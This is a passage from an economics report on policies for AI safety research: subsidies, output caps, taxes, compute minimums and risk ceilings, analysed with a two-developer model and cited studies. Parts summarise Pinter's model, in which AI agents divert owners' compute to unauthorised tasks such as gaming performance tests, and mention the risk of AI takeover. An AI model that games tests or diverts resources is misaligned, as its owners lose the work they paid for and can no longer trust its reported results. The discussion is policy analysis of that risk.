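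The closest evidence on AI research itself comes from *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues. They studied AI patents in 42 countries, including China, whose policies tend to fund companies directly and build infrastructure. They compared how each inventor's work changed after their country adopted a national AI policy with how it changed for inventors in countries without one. Inventors under a new policy filed more novel patents, meaning patents whose text had little in common with other AI patents of the time. But they filed fewer patents overall than they would have without the policy, and other patents cited their work less. Output began to recover after about three years.

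Liu and colleagues also found that the American government tends to fund novel AI patents and that most of these projects do not lead to breakthroughs, as one would expect from a funder that takes on risky work companies avoid. If the shortage of safety research is mainly in exploratory work, targeted grants seem better suited than a general tax credit. However, the study counts AI patents of every kind, and many safety methods are never patented. Because output recovers slowly, a government that judges a safety programme after a year or two may also cancel it just before it produces results.

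### Public funding in late 2026

The Alignment Project is the largest of the UK AI Security Institute's grant schemes described here. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute's announcement of the first grants, put the total at £27 million. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of up to £450,000.

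Universities, non-profits and companies could all apply. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, recipients get their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, and some also get computing credits. Payment in arrears makes it harder to take the money and do something else, which was the problem in China, but it can be difficult for small teams without savings.

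Some of the money is private. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also among the backers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that it would have no influence over the choice of projects and that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. If that is right, the fund should crowd out little private research, because the developers would not have done this work themselves.

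The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open a second round of *The Alignment Project* in the summer of 2026. According to the project's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Funding that stops and starts is a poor way to build a field in which results take years.

The five criteria for a first-stage application to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project do not include whether the research would happen without the grant. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund does have this condition. According to the institute's *Grants*, the fund offers universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have every reason to claim this, so the condition is hard to enforce. A better test would be to follow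 the 41 shortlisted Alignment Project proposals that did not get a grant and see how many went ahead anyway.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical proofs that software and AI systems behave as specified. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to give one non-profit £18 million to build specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would arrive soon "by default".

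This decision turned on whether the work would happen without a subsidy, and it saved public money for work that might not. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each finished system. ARIA will release its tools as open source, so any developer can use them. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their next models on these tools, which would make the models better at formal reasoning. He calls this a "win-win", but a safety subsidy can therefore also pay for capability research.

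Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a US tax credit for safety research. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would refund 25% of qualifying spending on safety and security for ten years. A developer would have to publish its findings, with redactions where publication would be dangerous, and maintain a public policy on how it manages risk. The publication rule is useful because it makes the developer share results that the public helped pay for. However, the list of qualifying research is broad and includes data privacy and human-AI collaboration.

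Spending would also have to exceed the previous year's, to avoid paying for research that developers already do. But if the credit covers only the increase, an extra dollar of research earns the developer 25 cents this year and raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which costs the developer 25 cents of credit then. At an interest rate of 10%, the developer gains about 2 cents. If the credit covers all spending once a developer exceeds last year's figure, the developer can collect it by spending just one dollar more than last year. A fixed baseline, such as average spending before the law passed, would avoid both problems.

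### What if reckless developers ignore the results?

A subsidy for safety research does not require developers to use the results. Careful developers may adopt a new safety test or safeguard even if it slows them down, while reckless developers skip it and perhaps gain an advantage. On this view, a subsidy alone makes the safest systems safer but does not improve the most dangerous ones.

Suppose that, in the model, one developer does no safety research and uses none of its rival's. Its systems still cause 40 dollars of harm per unit, or 3,600 dollars in total, however much the state spends. The best subsidy for the other developer is then about 64 dollars per point, and it raises total welfare by 217 dollars. That is less than a fifth of the 1,336 dollars gained from the best subsidy when both developers do research and use each other's results.

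How often developers decline to adopt a safety method will depend on what it costs them. Google and DeepSeek both adopted versions of Constitutional AI without being required to, and that method may well save money because it replaces some human judgements with machine ones. A long series of tests before each release offers no such saving. A funder can make adoption more likely by paying for research that makes safety methods cheaper to use.

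Arbel argues that research and regulation help each other. A regulator cannot require a safeguard that nobody has invented. Once some developers use a safeguard, courts can treat it as part of "reasonable care", the standard American negligence law uses to decide whether someone was careless. A developer that ignores it then risks paying for the damage, which raises the share of the harm it bears.

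He compares this to the three-point seat belt, which the Swedish carmaker Volvo introduced in 1959 and let its competitors use. The belt had to exist before anyone could require it, but American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal. Ford had offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over its competitors. So subsidised research can make a later rule possible, but if no rule or lawsuit follows, reckless developers can ignore the research for a long time.

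A government could also pay directly for the adoption of safeguards. Arbel suggests a tax credit, worth perhaps 10% of the price, for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate. Even reckless developers, including foreign ones that want American customers, would then have a commercial reason to adopt safeguards. But the credit would also make AI cheaper to use. In the model, developers already deploy too much, and the credit would increase deployment further unless it mainly moved customers from dangerous systems to safer ones.

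## What does a limit on output achieve on its own?

A limit on output acts on deployment, which a research subsidy does not correct. In the two-developer model, a limit can stop developers from deploying more than the planner wants, but it also gives them less reason to do safety research.

### The best cap in the model

Under the developer's research rule, γx = λq, research is proportional to output. A cap leaves less output for research to protect, so cutting output by a tenth also cuts research by a tenth.

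Capping output at the first-best deployment of 80 units lowers research from 2.5 to 2.2 points and raises welfare from 1,637 to 1,844 dollars per developer. A tighter cap raises welfare further, because 80 units is the right number for systems that cause 20 dollars of harm each, and these systems cause almost 37. The best cap, about 65 units, lowers research to 1.8 points and raises welfare to 1,949 dollars, which recovers 312 of the 763 dollars lost through unregulated choices.

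| Case | Deployment (q) | Research (x) | Harm per unit | Total harm per developer | Welfare per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90.9 | 2.5 | 36.2 | 3,293 | 1,637 |
| Cap at first-best deployment | 80.0 | 2.2 | 36.7 | 2,933 | 1,844 |
| Best cap | 65.0 | 1.8 | 37.3 | 2,423 | 1,949 |
| First-best | 80.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 1,600 | 2,400 |

The best limit on output cuts total harm by about a quarter, entirely by reducing the number of units produced. Each remaining unit causes about a dollar more harm than it would without the limit.

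The last unit under this cap is worth 35 dollars to its user and causes 37 dollars of harm, but allowing it also leads the developer to do slightly more research, which is worth about 2 dollars to society. A regulator who overlooked this extra research would tighten the cap to about 63.

A cap works best when research can't do much. If research cost ten times as much (γ = 90), the best cap would be about 60 units and would recover 93% of the welfare lost. A cap doesn't help if developers pay for all the harm their systems cause. In that case they deploy 72 units, which is fewer than the planner wants, and a cap below that would reduce both deployment and research.

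### Caps and taxes

A tax can produce the same result as the best cap. If developers pay 26 dollars for each unit they deploy, they choose to deploy 65 units and do 1.8 points of research. The tax doesn't change the research rule, because a developer owes the same 26 dollars whether a unit is safe or dangerous.

The two policies differ in who gets the money. Under the cap, each developer makes a profit of about 3,766 dollars, down from 4,107. Under the tax, it makes about 2,095, and the state collects the other 1,671. Climate policy raises the same issue. *General Equilibrium Theory for Climate Change* (2023) sets out the argument that free permits raise firms' profits and so benefit shareholders, who tend to be wealthier, while a government can return tax revenue to everyone equally. A government could also auction the permits.

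A tax and a cap also differ when the regulator is wrong about the value of AI. Suppose the first unit turns out to be worth 120 dollars instead of 100. Developers paying the tax expand to 85 units, close to the new optimum of 87, while the cap holds them at 65 and costs society about 217 dollars per developer. The tax does well here because each further unit adds roughly the same harm. If harm rose sharply beyond some level of deployment, expansion under a tax could be disastrous, and a cap would be safer. A tax may also fail to guarantee any particular quantity. In *General Equilibrium Theory for Climate Change* (2023), a single tax rate can be compatible with several outcomes for the whole economy, and in one example no rate ensures that every outcome meets the emissions target.

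### When developers already hold back output

So far, each developer has collected the full value of its AI from its users. Suppose instead that it must charge every user the same price and has a constant production cost per unit. To sell one more unit, it must then lower the price for everyone, so it stops at 45 units, well below the best cap of 65.

A cap at 65 now has no effect, and a cap at 40 reduces welfare from 1,769 to 1,661 dollars. Forcing the developer to deploy more would raise welfare, because one more unit saves users about 46 dollars through the lower price, while it reduces the developer's profit by about a dollar and causes outsiders about 27 dollars in harm.

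*Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control* (2026) makes a similar case for a minimum on a monopolist's capacity. The monopolist has already chosen its most profitable output, so a small increase barely reduces its profit, and customers gain much more than it loses. *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025) recounts Barnett's 1980 result that a corrective tax on a monopolist can reduce the harm to outsiders but worsen the shortage of its product. In the model in *A Mean Field Game approach for pollution regulation of competitive firms* (2024), a cap on pollution hurts a monopoly more than it hurts firms that compete with each other.

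A regulator therefore needs to know why a developer deploys as much as it does. High prices or long waiting lists don't show the reason, because they can occur both when a developer is short of chips and when it is keeping them for research.

### A charge on computing capacity

A government could also charge developers for the computing capacity they install, although capacity is only a rough measure of output. Pinter (2026) studies such a charge in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In his model, firms hand their computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to tasks the owners did not authorise, such as gaming a performance test instead of doing the work. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Each firm ignores its contribution to that risk when it decides how much capacity to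 install.

In an economy with one industry, firms install too much capacity. Pinter gives an example in which they install 1 unit, but welfare would be highest at 0.86. The extra capacity raises the common risk. It also bids up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more.

The result can reverse when there are two industries. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other. If the low-diversion industry expands, the high-diversion industry's product becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so agents there have more to gain from useful work. A small charge on the high-diversion industry raises welfare, while the same charge on the low-diversion industry lowers it. Charging both at the same rate raises welfare slightly, because the gain from the first outweighs the loss from the second.

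A common charge was still beneficial when Pinter tried 27 combinations of the agents' rewards. But the benefit is small. A charge equal to a tenth of the average marginal cost of installing capacity is worth as much as a 0.047% rise in consumption. He chose the parameters for illustration and cautions that setting a separate rate for each industry would require precise calibration.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for work it has not done. Welfare rises if owners together move a little spending from capacity to verification, even in cases where adding verification without cutting capacity would not raise it. A charge on capacity may not cause this shift, because it also raises the cost of any chips a developer uses for safety work.

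### Where the freed compute goes

When a cap binds in the two-developer model, the resources it frees leave the industry. But real developers use the same chips to serve customers, do safety research and make AI systems more capable. A cap on deployment leaves some of those chips idle, which could make safety research cheaper.

If computing power (compute) accounts for half the cost of safety research and idle chips cost nothing to use, γ halves to 4.5. Under a cap of 65 units, developers then do 3.6 points of research, more than they do without regulation. The cost of research has to fall by more than 29% to make up for the smaller output.

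If a cap on deployment freed up chips, a developer would probably rather use them for capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a registration statement in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and itself as primarily a research company, and says that demand has historically exceeded its available compute. Gan infers that Anthropic sells less than customers would buy because it wants to keep compute for research. For a developer like this, a deployment cap on its own could speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

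*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, therefore proposes regulating what developers do with their chips. Under its compute minimums, a developer would have to spend perhaps 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. This limits capability growth while setting a minimum for deployment. The group is mainly worried about humanity losing control of future systems, and it sees wide use of existing models as a way for companies to keep earning money in the meantime.

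Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check how they use their compute. One foreseeable form of evasion is for a developer to sell access to a customer that uses it to produce training data and sells the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' usage.

Telling safety research from capability research is harder, since much work contributes to both. The proposal addresses this by requiring developers to publish the results and most of the code from work done with their safety compute. A developer that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. In the two-developer model, the rule pushes the spillover rate β towards 1, which discourages misuse of the safety compute and spreads safety methods to rivals.

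Publication could make safety experiments less relevant, because companies may keep their best code out of them to protect it. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent it all on capability research, and adjusting the rules before raising it.

According to Gan, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, which is less than 6% of its total compute. A 25% minimum would at least quadruple that share, but it would not ensure that the extra research was any good.

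### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A regulator that wants more compute for safety research has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these two options. He models one developer during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

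Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers also learn from the systems they already run. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, subject to two limits. Customers may lose services worth no more than 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. And no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, a deadline that stands in for a rival catching up. (Gan models competing labs in a companion paper.)

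Moving compute from customers to safety research gives customers less service until the takeoff period ends, but it doesn't delay anything. Moving compute from capability research instead gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At the allocation Gan examines, this reduces risk by 25% more per unit of compute than taking it from customers. However, it also delays better models and the date when capability research ends and frees its chips.

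The choice depends on how many of those chips customers can then use. If they can use all of them, their share of compute rises to 95% at the end of the takeoff period, and delay means losing a lot of service. Taking compute from customers then removes about a third more risk than taking it from capability research, for the same loss of service. If customers can't use any of the chips, their share stays at 45%, and taking compute from capability research removes about a third more. The two options break even at a customer share of 63.5%, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Above it, taking compute from customers removes more risk for the same loss of service.

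Suppose the extra compute for safety research is taken from serving customers. If the split stays constant, the regulator can raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers the probability to 51%, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risks. This schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% about halfway to the final level of capability. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point.

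Gan took the 75% starting point from an example by the AI Futures Project, and he states that his numbers are implications of that example, not estimates. If the starting point is 25%, the same kind of schedule reduces it to 14% and the funding threshold does not change. If it is 10%, roughly the top of the range of survey medians that Gan cites, the schedule reduces it to about 5%. His answer on who should pay therefore does not depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which is useful because that probability is unknown.

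The threshold depends heavily on other assumptions. It rises to 97% if capability research uses 65% of compute instead of 50%, because taking a percentage point from a larger share causes less delay. It also rises when the regulator takes more from customers. Once they may lose about 30% of the value of their services, capability research is the better source of compute whatever happens to the freed chips. If each extra unit of service were worth as much as the last, the threshold would fall to 36.5%, and the compute should come from customers in either case.

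Some evidence points towards capability research. Gan's answer changes at a research share of about 64%, and according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below that threshold.

The main implication for an output limit is that reducing service to customers can improve safety considerably if the freed compute goes to safety research. Gan assumes it does. His developer has no aims of its own and follows the regulator's allocation. The developers in the two-developer model would instead cut their research under such a limit.

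### A limit that loosens as systems become safer

A fixed cap gives a developer no reward for making its systems safer. A regulator can change this by letting safer systems deploy more widely. In the two-developer model, suppose it limits each developer's total expected harm instead of its output:

units allowed = harm ceiling ÷ harm per unit

The best ceiling on total harm is about 1,770 dollars per developer. With this ceiling, research rises to 9.3 points, harm per unit falls to 26 dollars, and each developer deploys 68 units. Welfare is 2,327 dollars, compared with 1,949 dollars under the best fixed cap.

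The difference comes from how much a developer gains from research. Under the fixed cap, another point of research saves a developer 16 dollars, its quarter share of the harm prevented. Under the harm ceiling, another point lets the developer deploy between two and three more units, which together are worth about 84 dollars to it. Research still falls short of the first-best 13.3 points because the developer gets no credit for making its rival's systems safer.

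This works only if the regulator can measure harm per unit. The same 84 dollars rewards anything that makes a system look a dollar safer, including choosing easy tests or pressuring the assessor. A minimum safety standard needs less precise measurement, but it gives developers no reason to exceed it.

The AI Futures Project regards a limit on risk as the best form of regulation if governments can make it work. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's planned operations, and the government would set a ceiling of perhaps 1% a month. A company could advance as fast as it liked as long as it could show that its risk was below the ceiling. It could meet the ceiling in ways that a compute minimum doesn't reward, such as paying for closer monitoring or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

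One percent a month is a very high risk. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours. If three companies each ran that 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the combined chance of disaster would be about 42%. The project chose 1% to match its example, in which regulation reduces the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

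The proposal also lists its own weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. A monthly ceiling would also give companies little reason to do safety research that takes years to pay off. In the two-developer model, research takes effect immediately, so the model overstates how much a harm ceiling would encourage exploratory research, which developers probably neglect most.

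A rule can also stay inactive until AI becomes more dangerous. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the American think tank Institute for Progress, propose this for AI systems that do AI research. Their plan would define in advance which activities pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. This avoids limiting output while the risk is low, but someone has to choose the thresholds before the danger is well understood.

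### Delay as a source of safety

A limit that slows the growth of capability can make AI safer even if nobody spends more on safety research, because the research already under way has more time to produce results. But a slower transition also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan's model includes both effects:

risk per month = (risk from a month at this capability + risk per advance × advances per month) × e^(−safety knowledge)

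Slower progress adds months at each level of capability, and each month carries some risk. Delay alone doesn't change the risk that comes with each advance, since the same advances still happen, just later. But safety knowledge grows in the meantime, and in the baseline, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts all later risk by about 64%.

At the allocation Gan examines, the benefit of extra learning time is more than five times the harm from longer exposure. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the harm would exceed the benefit. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down this way would only add danger.

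Gan bases his figure for the productivity of safety research on the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. He treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates the productivity that would produce it. His model therefore assumes that delay makes AI much safer, so its results are not evidence for that claim.

Reducing capability research also causes less delay than one might expect. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the share of compute it devotes to capability research finishes only about four months later, because its total compute keeps growing.

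The AI Futures Project proposes another way to slow progress: letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would have the largest effect when AI is improving fastest. It would also give the public access to new models before companies used them to build the next generation.

Sources disagree to some extent about when to slow down. When Gan's best schedules cut capability research, they cut it mostly at the start, because an early delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before every later advance. The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for the later stages, when the risks are larger and more capable AI could help with safety research. It criticises fixed compute shares because most of the delay they produce comes too early. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout, so it leaves out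 the main reason for saving the delay until later.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, so a limit in the United States alone could provide only about a year of extra time.

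## Which instrument, or which combination, reaches the best outcome?

In the two-developer model, the best subsidy makes AI much safer but leads developers to deploy too much of it. The best cap reduces deployment but leaves each unit about as dangerous as before. A government that uses both policies can correct developers' decisions about both safety research and deployment, and reach the first-best outcome.

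| Policy | Deployment (q) | Research (x) | Harm per unit | Welfare per developer | Share of lost welfare recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 2.5 | 36.2 | 1,637 | 0% |
| Best cap alone (65 units) | 65.0 | 1.8 | 37.3 | 1,949 | 41% |
| Best subsidy alone (115 dollars per point) | 95.8 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 2,305 | 88% |
| Cap of 80 units and subsidy of 100 dollars per point | 80.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 2,400 | 100% |
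| First-best | 80.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 2,400 | 100% |

The gains from the two policies overlap, because a unit that a cap removes no longer needs research to make it safe. If a government already pays the best subsidy, adding a cap and adjusting the subsidy gains only another 95 dollars per developer. If it already has the best cap, adding a subsidy and loosening the cap gains 451 dollars.

### How to set the subsidy and the limit

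A subsidized developer does research until γx = λq + σ, where σ is the payment per point. The planner does research until γx = (1 + β)q. The two rules match when:

σ = (1 + β − λ)q = 1.25 × 80 = 100 dollars

Of this, 60 dollars is for the harm to outsiders that a point of research prevents in the developer's own systems. The other 40 dollars is for the harm it prevents in the rival's systems.

If the government uses a tax on output instead of a cap, it needs a rate that makes developers stop at 80 units. A developer deploys until the value of the next unit equals its own share of the harm plus the tax, while the planner counts all the harm. The tax must therefore cover the part that the developer ignores:

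tax = (1 − λ) × remaining harm per unit = 0.75 × 20 = 15 dollars

The best tax rate is 26 dollars when a tax is the only policy. It falls to 15 dollars when research is also subsidized, because the subsidized research makes each unit safer. For the same reason, the best cap rises from 65 to 80 units. A government that sets its cap and subsidy separately will probably get at least one of them wrong.

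A cap and a subsidy together can still recover most of the welfare loss if the subsidy is too small. With a cap of 80 units and a subsidy of 50 dollars, developers do 7.8 points of research and welfare is 2,261 dollars, which recovers 82% of the loss. The 25% tax credit that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed is a far smaller subsidy. The best cap for it is about 67 units, and together they recover only 47%.

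The choice between a cap and a tax again decides who pays. At 100 dollars a point, the subsidy costs the state 1,333 dollars per developer. With a cap, each developer earns a profit of 4,933 dollars, compared with 4,107 without any policy, so the industry might well support combining the subsidy with a cap. With a tax, each developer's profit is 3,733 dollars, and the tax raises 1,200 dollars towards the subsidy. The state could also auction permits for the 80 units, which would sell for 15 dollars each if developers bid what the permits were worth to them.

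If the state refunds five sixths of the research bill instead, it gets the same research for 667 dollars, which is less than the tax raises. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on spending to reduce AI risk by asking whether a tax on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, should fund safety research.

### Why two decisions usually need two instruments

Under the Tinbergen rule, named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. The safety model has two targets, the right amount of deployment and the right amount of research, so a single instrument can't normally achieve both.

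The number of decisions matters more than the number of market failures, although people often state the rule as one instrument for each failure. The subsidy of 100 dollars corrects both unpaid harm and spillovers because both reduce research. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives another example, a preliminary model in which two developers choose only when to release a system. They release too early because they ignore part of the harm and because each wants to be first. A tax equal to the harm corrects only for the ignored harm. A minimum quality standard set at the right level can correct both problems because it determines the release time, which is the only decision the developers make.

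The same pair of instruments appears in research on ordinary industries. *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries* (Leahy and Neary, 1997) extends d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model to any number of firms, competing on either quantity or price. In the extended model, a government reaches the first-best if it subsidizes both research and output, but only a second-best if it subsidizes research alone. The firms produce too little because they have market power, and they cause no harm to outsiders, so the government pays them to produce more. For AI developers with market power, a single output instrument could still correct deployment, but it might have to be a subsidy instead of a tax.

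Leahy and Neary also consider a government that can't commit to its output policy in advance. If firms know that more research will get them a larger output subsidy later, they do more research, and the government can offer a smaller research subsidy. The same thing happens in the safety model if a regulator waits to see how safe the systems are before setting the cap. Each point of research then loosens a developer's cap, so even without a subsidy, research rises to 4.6 points, and welfare reaches about 2,143 dollars, compared with 1,949 under the best fixed cap. The subsidy needed for the first-best falls from 100 to 85 dollars.

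The two-instrument rule has exceptions. If developers pay for all the harm from their own systems, a research subsidy is enough. A single charge on harm also does nearly as well as two instruments. If each developer pays 1.23 dollars in total for every dollar of harm its systems cause, it makes the same choices as under the best ceiling on total harm, because the charge and the ceiling both limit harm. Either one recovers 90% of the loss. The charge exceeds the harm to make up for the spillover that developers ignore, but the excess also leads them to deploy less than the planner wants.

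### If the government can use only one

In the table, the best subsidy beats the best cap because research in the model costs little compared with the harm it prevents. The ranking depends on γ, which sets how steeply the cost of research rises.

| Cost of research (γ) | No policy | Best cap alone | Best subsidy alone | Both (first-best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,637 | 1,949 | 2,305 | 2,400 |
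| 15.3 | 1,517 | 1,885 | 1,885 | 2,110 |
| 90 | 1,378 | 1,814 | 1,436 | 1,846 |

When γ is 90, the planner does only about one point of research and relies on lowering deployment to about 62 units, which a cap can achieve but a subsidy can't. When γ is about 15.3, the two policies are equally good, but each recovers only about 62% of the loss, so neither is a close substitute for using both.

The best subsidy is also far larger than governments normally offer. At a γ of 9, a subsidy must cover about 57% of the cost of the last point of research to outperform the best cap. A 25% credit recovers only 11% of the loss, compared with 41% for the cap. So even if research is productive, a government that can offer only a modest subsidy would do better with a well-chosen cap, if it can enforce one.

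No published model appears to compare a subsidy for safety research with an output cap for AI developers. The closest match, from environmental economics, is *Environmental Regulations in Private and Mixed Duopolies* (Lee and Park, 2020), which compares a research subsidy with a pollution tax in a two-firm industry with spillovers.

The two firms sell the same product in one market. Each unit of output causes one unit of pollution, and research removes some of it:

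pollution = own output − own research − β × rival's research

Research costs γ/2 times the square of the amount done, as in the safety model. The damage is the square of the two firms' total pollution, so each additional unit adds more damage than the last. Firms bear none of this damage and do no research unless the government gives them a reason to.

The government first sets its policy, then firms choose research, and then they choose output. Lee and Park solve these steps in reverse order. A is the price buyers would pay for the first unit. With a pollution tax of t, each firm produces (A − t)/4 units and does t/γ points of research. With a subsidy of s per point, each firm produces A/4 units and does s/γ points of research. The government then picks the tax or subsidy that raises welfare most.

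A tax reduces pollution by making firms produce less and do research to avoid paying it. But the firms already hold back output to keep the price up, and the tax makes them hold back more. The government therefore chooses a tax too low to bring research to its first-best level, and output still ends up below its own first-best level. A subsidy doesn't reduce output, which is an advantage if output is too low but a problem if pollution remains high.

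With A at 100 and β at 0.5, the formulas give welfare of 625 without any policy. If research is cheap (γ = 4), the best subsidy raises welfare to 2,356, close to the first-best of 2,364, while the best tax raises it to 2,207. If research is more expensive (γ = 20), the tax gives 1,669 and the subsidy only 1,401, compared with a first-best of 1,737. Subsidized firms in this case each produce 25 units, when about 17 would be best.

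Lee and Park prove that such a threshold always exists. The subsidy is better when γ is below it, and the tax is better when γ is above it. The sign of the difference between the two welfare formulas depends on a quadratic in γ, whose single positive root is the threshold. The threshold rises with the spillover rate, from about 2.8 with no spillover to 8.6 when β is 0.5 and 18.6 with full spillover. In the safety model, the γ at which the cap and the subsidy are equally good also rises, from about 9.4 when β is 0.2 to 22.7 when β is 0.8. With more spillover, each point of research protects more people, so research is worth subsidizing even if it costs more.

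The same ranking appears in two models with quite different assumptions, which makes it more believable. In Lee and Park's model, research removes a fixed amount of pollution however much a firm produces. In the safety model, research lowers the harm from every unit, so it prevents more harm when deployment is high, and subsidized developers deploy more. Lee and Park's tax also falls on pollution, so it rewards research, while a tax on AI output does not and is therefore a weaker policy.

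Lee and Park also study an industry in which one of the two firms is publicly owned and maximizes welfare instead of profit. The threshold is higher in that case, so the subsidy is the better choice over a wider range of research costs. This result might strengthen the case for subsidies if governments came to own AI developers and those developers pursued the public interest.

A government that can use both policies may not always want to subsidize research. Lee and Park cite a 2011 analysis by Youssef and Dinar in which the best combination includes a tax on research when pollution is damaging enough, plausibly because a high pollution tax already gives firms a strong reason to do research. An output tax on AI gives developers no such reason, so this result is unlikely to apply to AI unless the government charges for harm directly.

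Pollution policy also has the advantage that regulators can measure a power station's emissions, whereas they cannot directly measure the expected harm of an AI system. A charge on harm is the best-performing single policy in the safety model, but it also requires the most information.

### The cost of raising public money

The taxes that fund a subsidy discourage some useful work and investment, a cost not included so far. Suppose this costs society an extra 30 cents for each dollar of subsidy.

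The best subsidy then falls from 115 to about 65 dollars per point. Developers do 9.8 points of research instead of 15.4, and welfare falls from 2,305 to 1,987 dollars. That is only 39 dollars more than welfare under the best cap, which costs the state nothing in the model. The two policies are now equally good at a γ of about 9.7 instead of 15.3, so a small error in the estimated cost of research could reverse the ranking.

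Some of this loss comes from paying a flat amount per point. If the state instead refunds a share of research costs, the best refund is about 78%, and welfare is 2,106 dollars. The subsidy then outperforms the cap by a wider margin.

The cost of public money also affects the combined policy. If the government caps output with free permits and pays a flat subsidy, welfare is highest, at 2,175 dollars, with a cap of about 72 units and a subsidy of about 53 dollars. If it uses the output tax of 15 dollars instead, it needs only 133 dollars per developer from other sources to pay the full subsidy. Raising that money costs society 40 dollars, which leaves welfare at 2,360 dollars. When public money is expensive, taxing output or auctioning permits is therefore better than giving permits away.

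Tsoy finds a similar trade-off in a model of a company that supplies AI to others. Audits and fines increase investment in safety without public money, but they reduce the profits from adopting AI and so may slow adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, but the government has to pay for them.

### Choosing before the facts are in

A regulator has to choose policies before it knows how productive safety research will be. Suppose it sets a cap of 80 units and a subsidy of 100 dollars because it believes γ is 9, but γ is actually 90. Developers then do only 1.3 points of research, and welfare is 1,680 dollars, compared with 1,846 dollars at the first-best. If the regulator instead believes γ is 90 when it is actually 9, it sets a cap of about 62 units and a subsidy of 77 dollars for systems that research could make much safer. Welfare is then 2,272 dollars, compared with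 2,400 dollars at the first-best.

In the worse of these two cases, the pair still recovers about 65% of the welfare lost without any policy. The best subsidy for a γ of 9 recovers only 12% if γ turns out to be 90. The cap of 65 units recovers 91% in that case but only 41% if γ is 9. A government that is unsure whether safety research works well has an extra reason to use both policies, because each limits the loss when the other performs poorly.

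Gan reaches a related conclusion in his model of how a developer divides its computing power. A regulator that commits to fixed shares before it knows how safety research works loses little in the cases he tested, unless safety research also advances capability. In that case, learning more before committing becomes valuable, because the effect on capability changes which divisions the regulator can accept.

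Uncertainty also affects the choice between a tax and a cap. The standard analysis is by the economist Martin Weitzman, from 1974. Suppose that the value of AI turns out to be θ dollars per unit higher or lower than the regulator expected. Developers know this but the regulator finds out too late. Under a cap, deployment stays where it was. Under a tax, it changes by θ divided by b, where b is how quickly the value of the next unit falls as deployment rises. If the harm from the next unit rises by h dollars with each unit deployed, the advantage of the tax over the cap is:

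θ² × (b − h) ÷ 2b²

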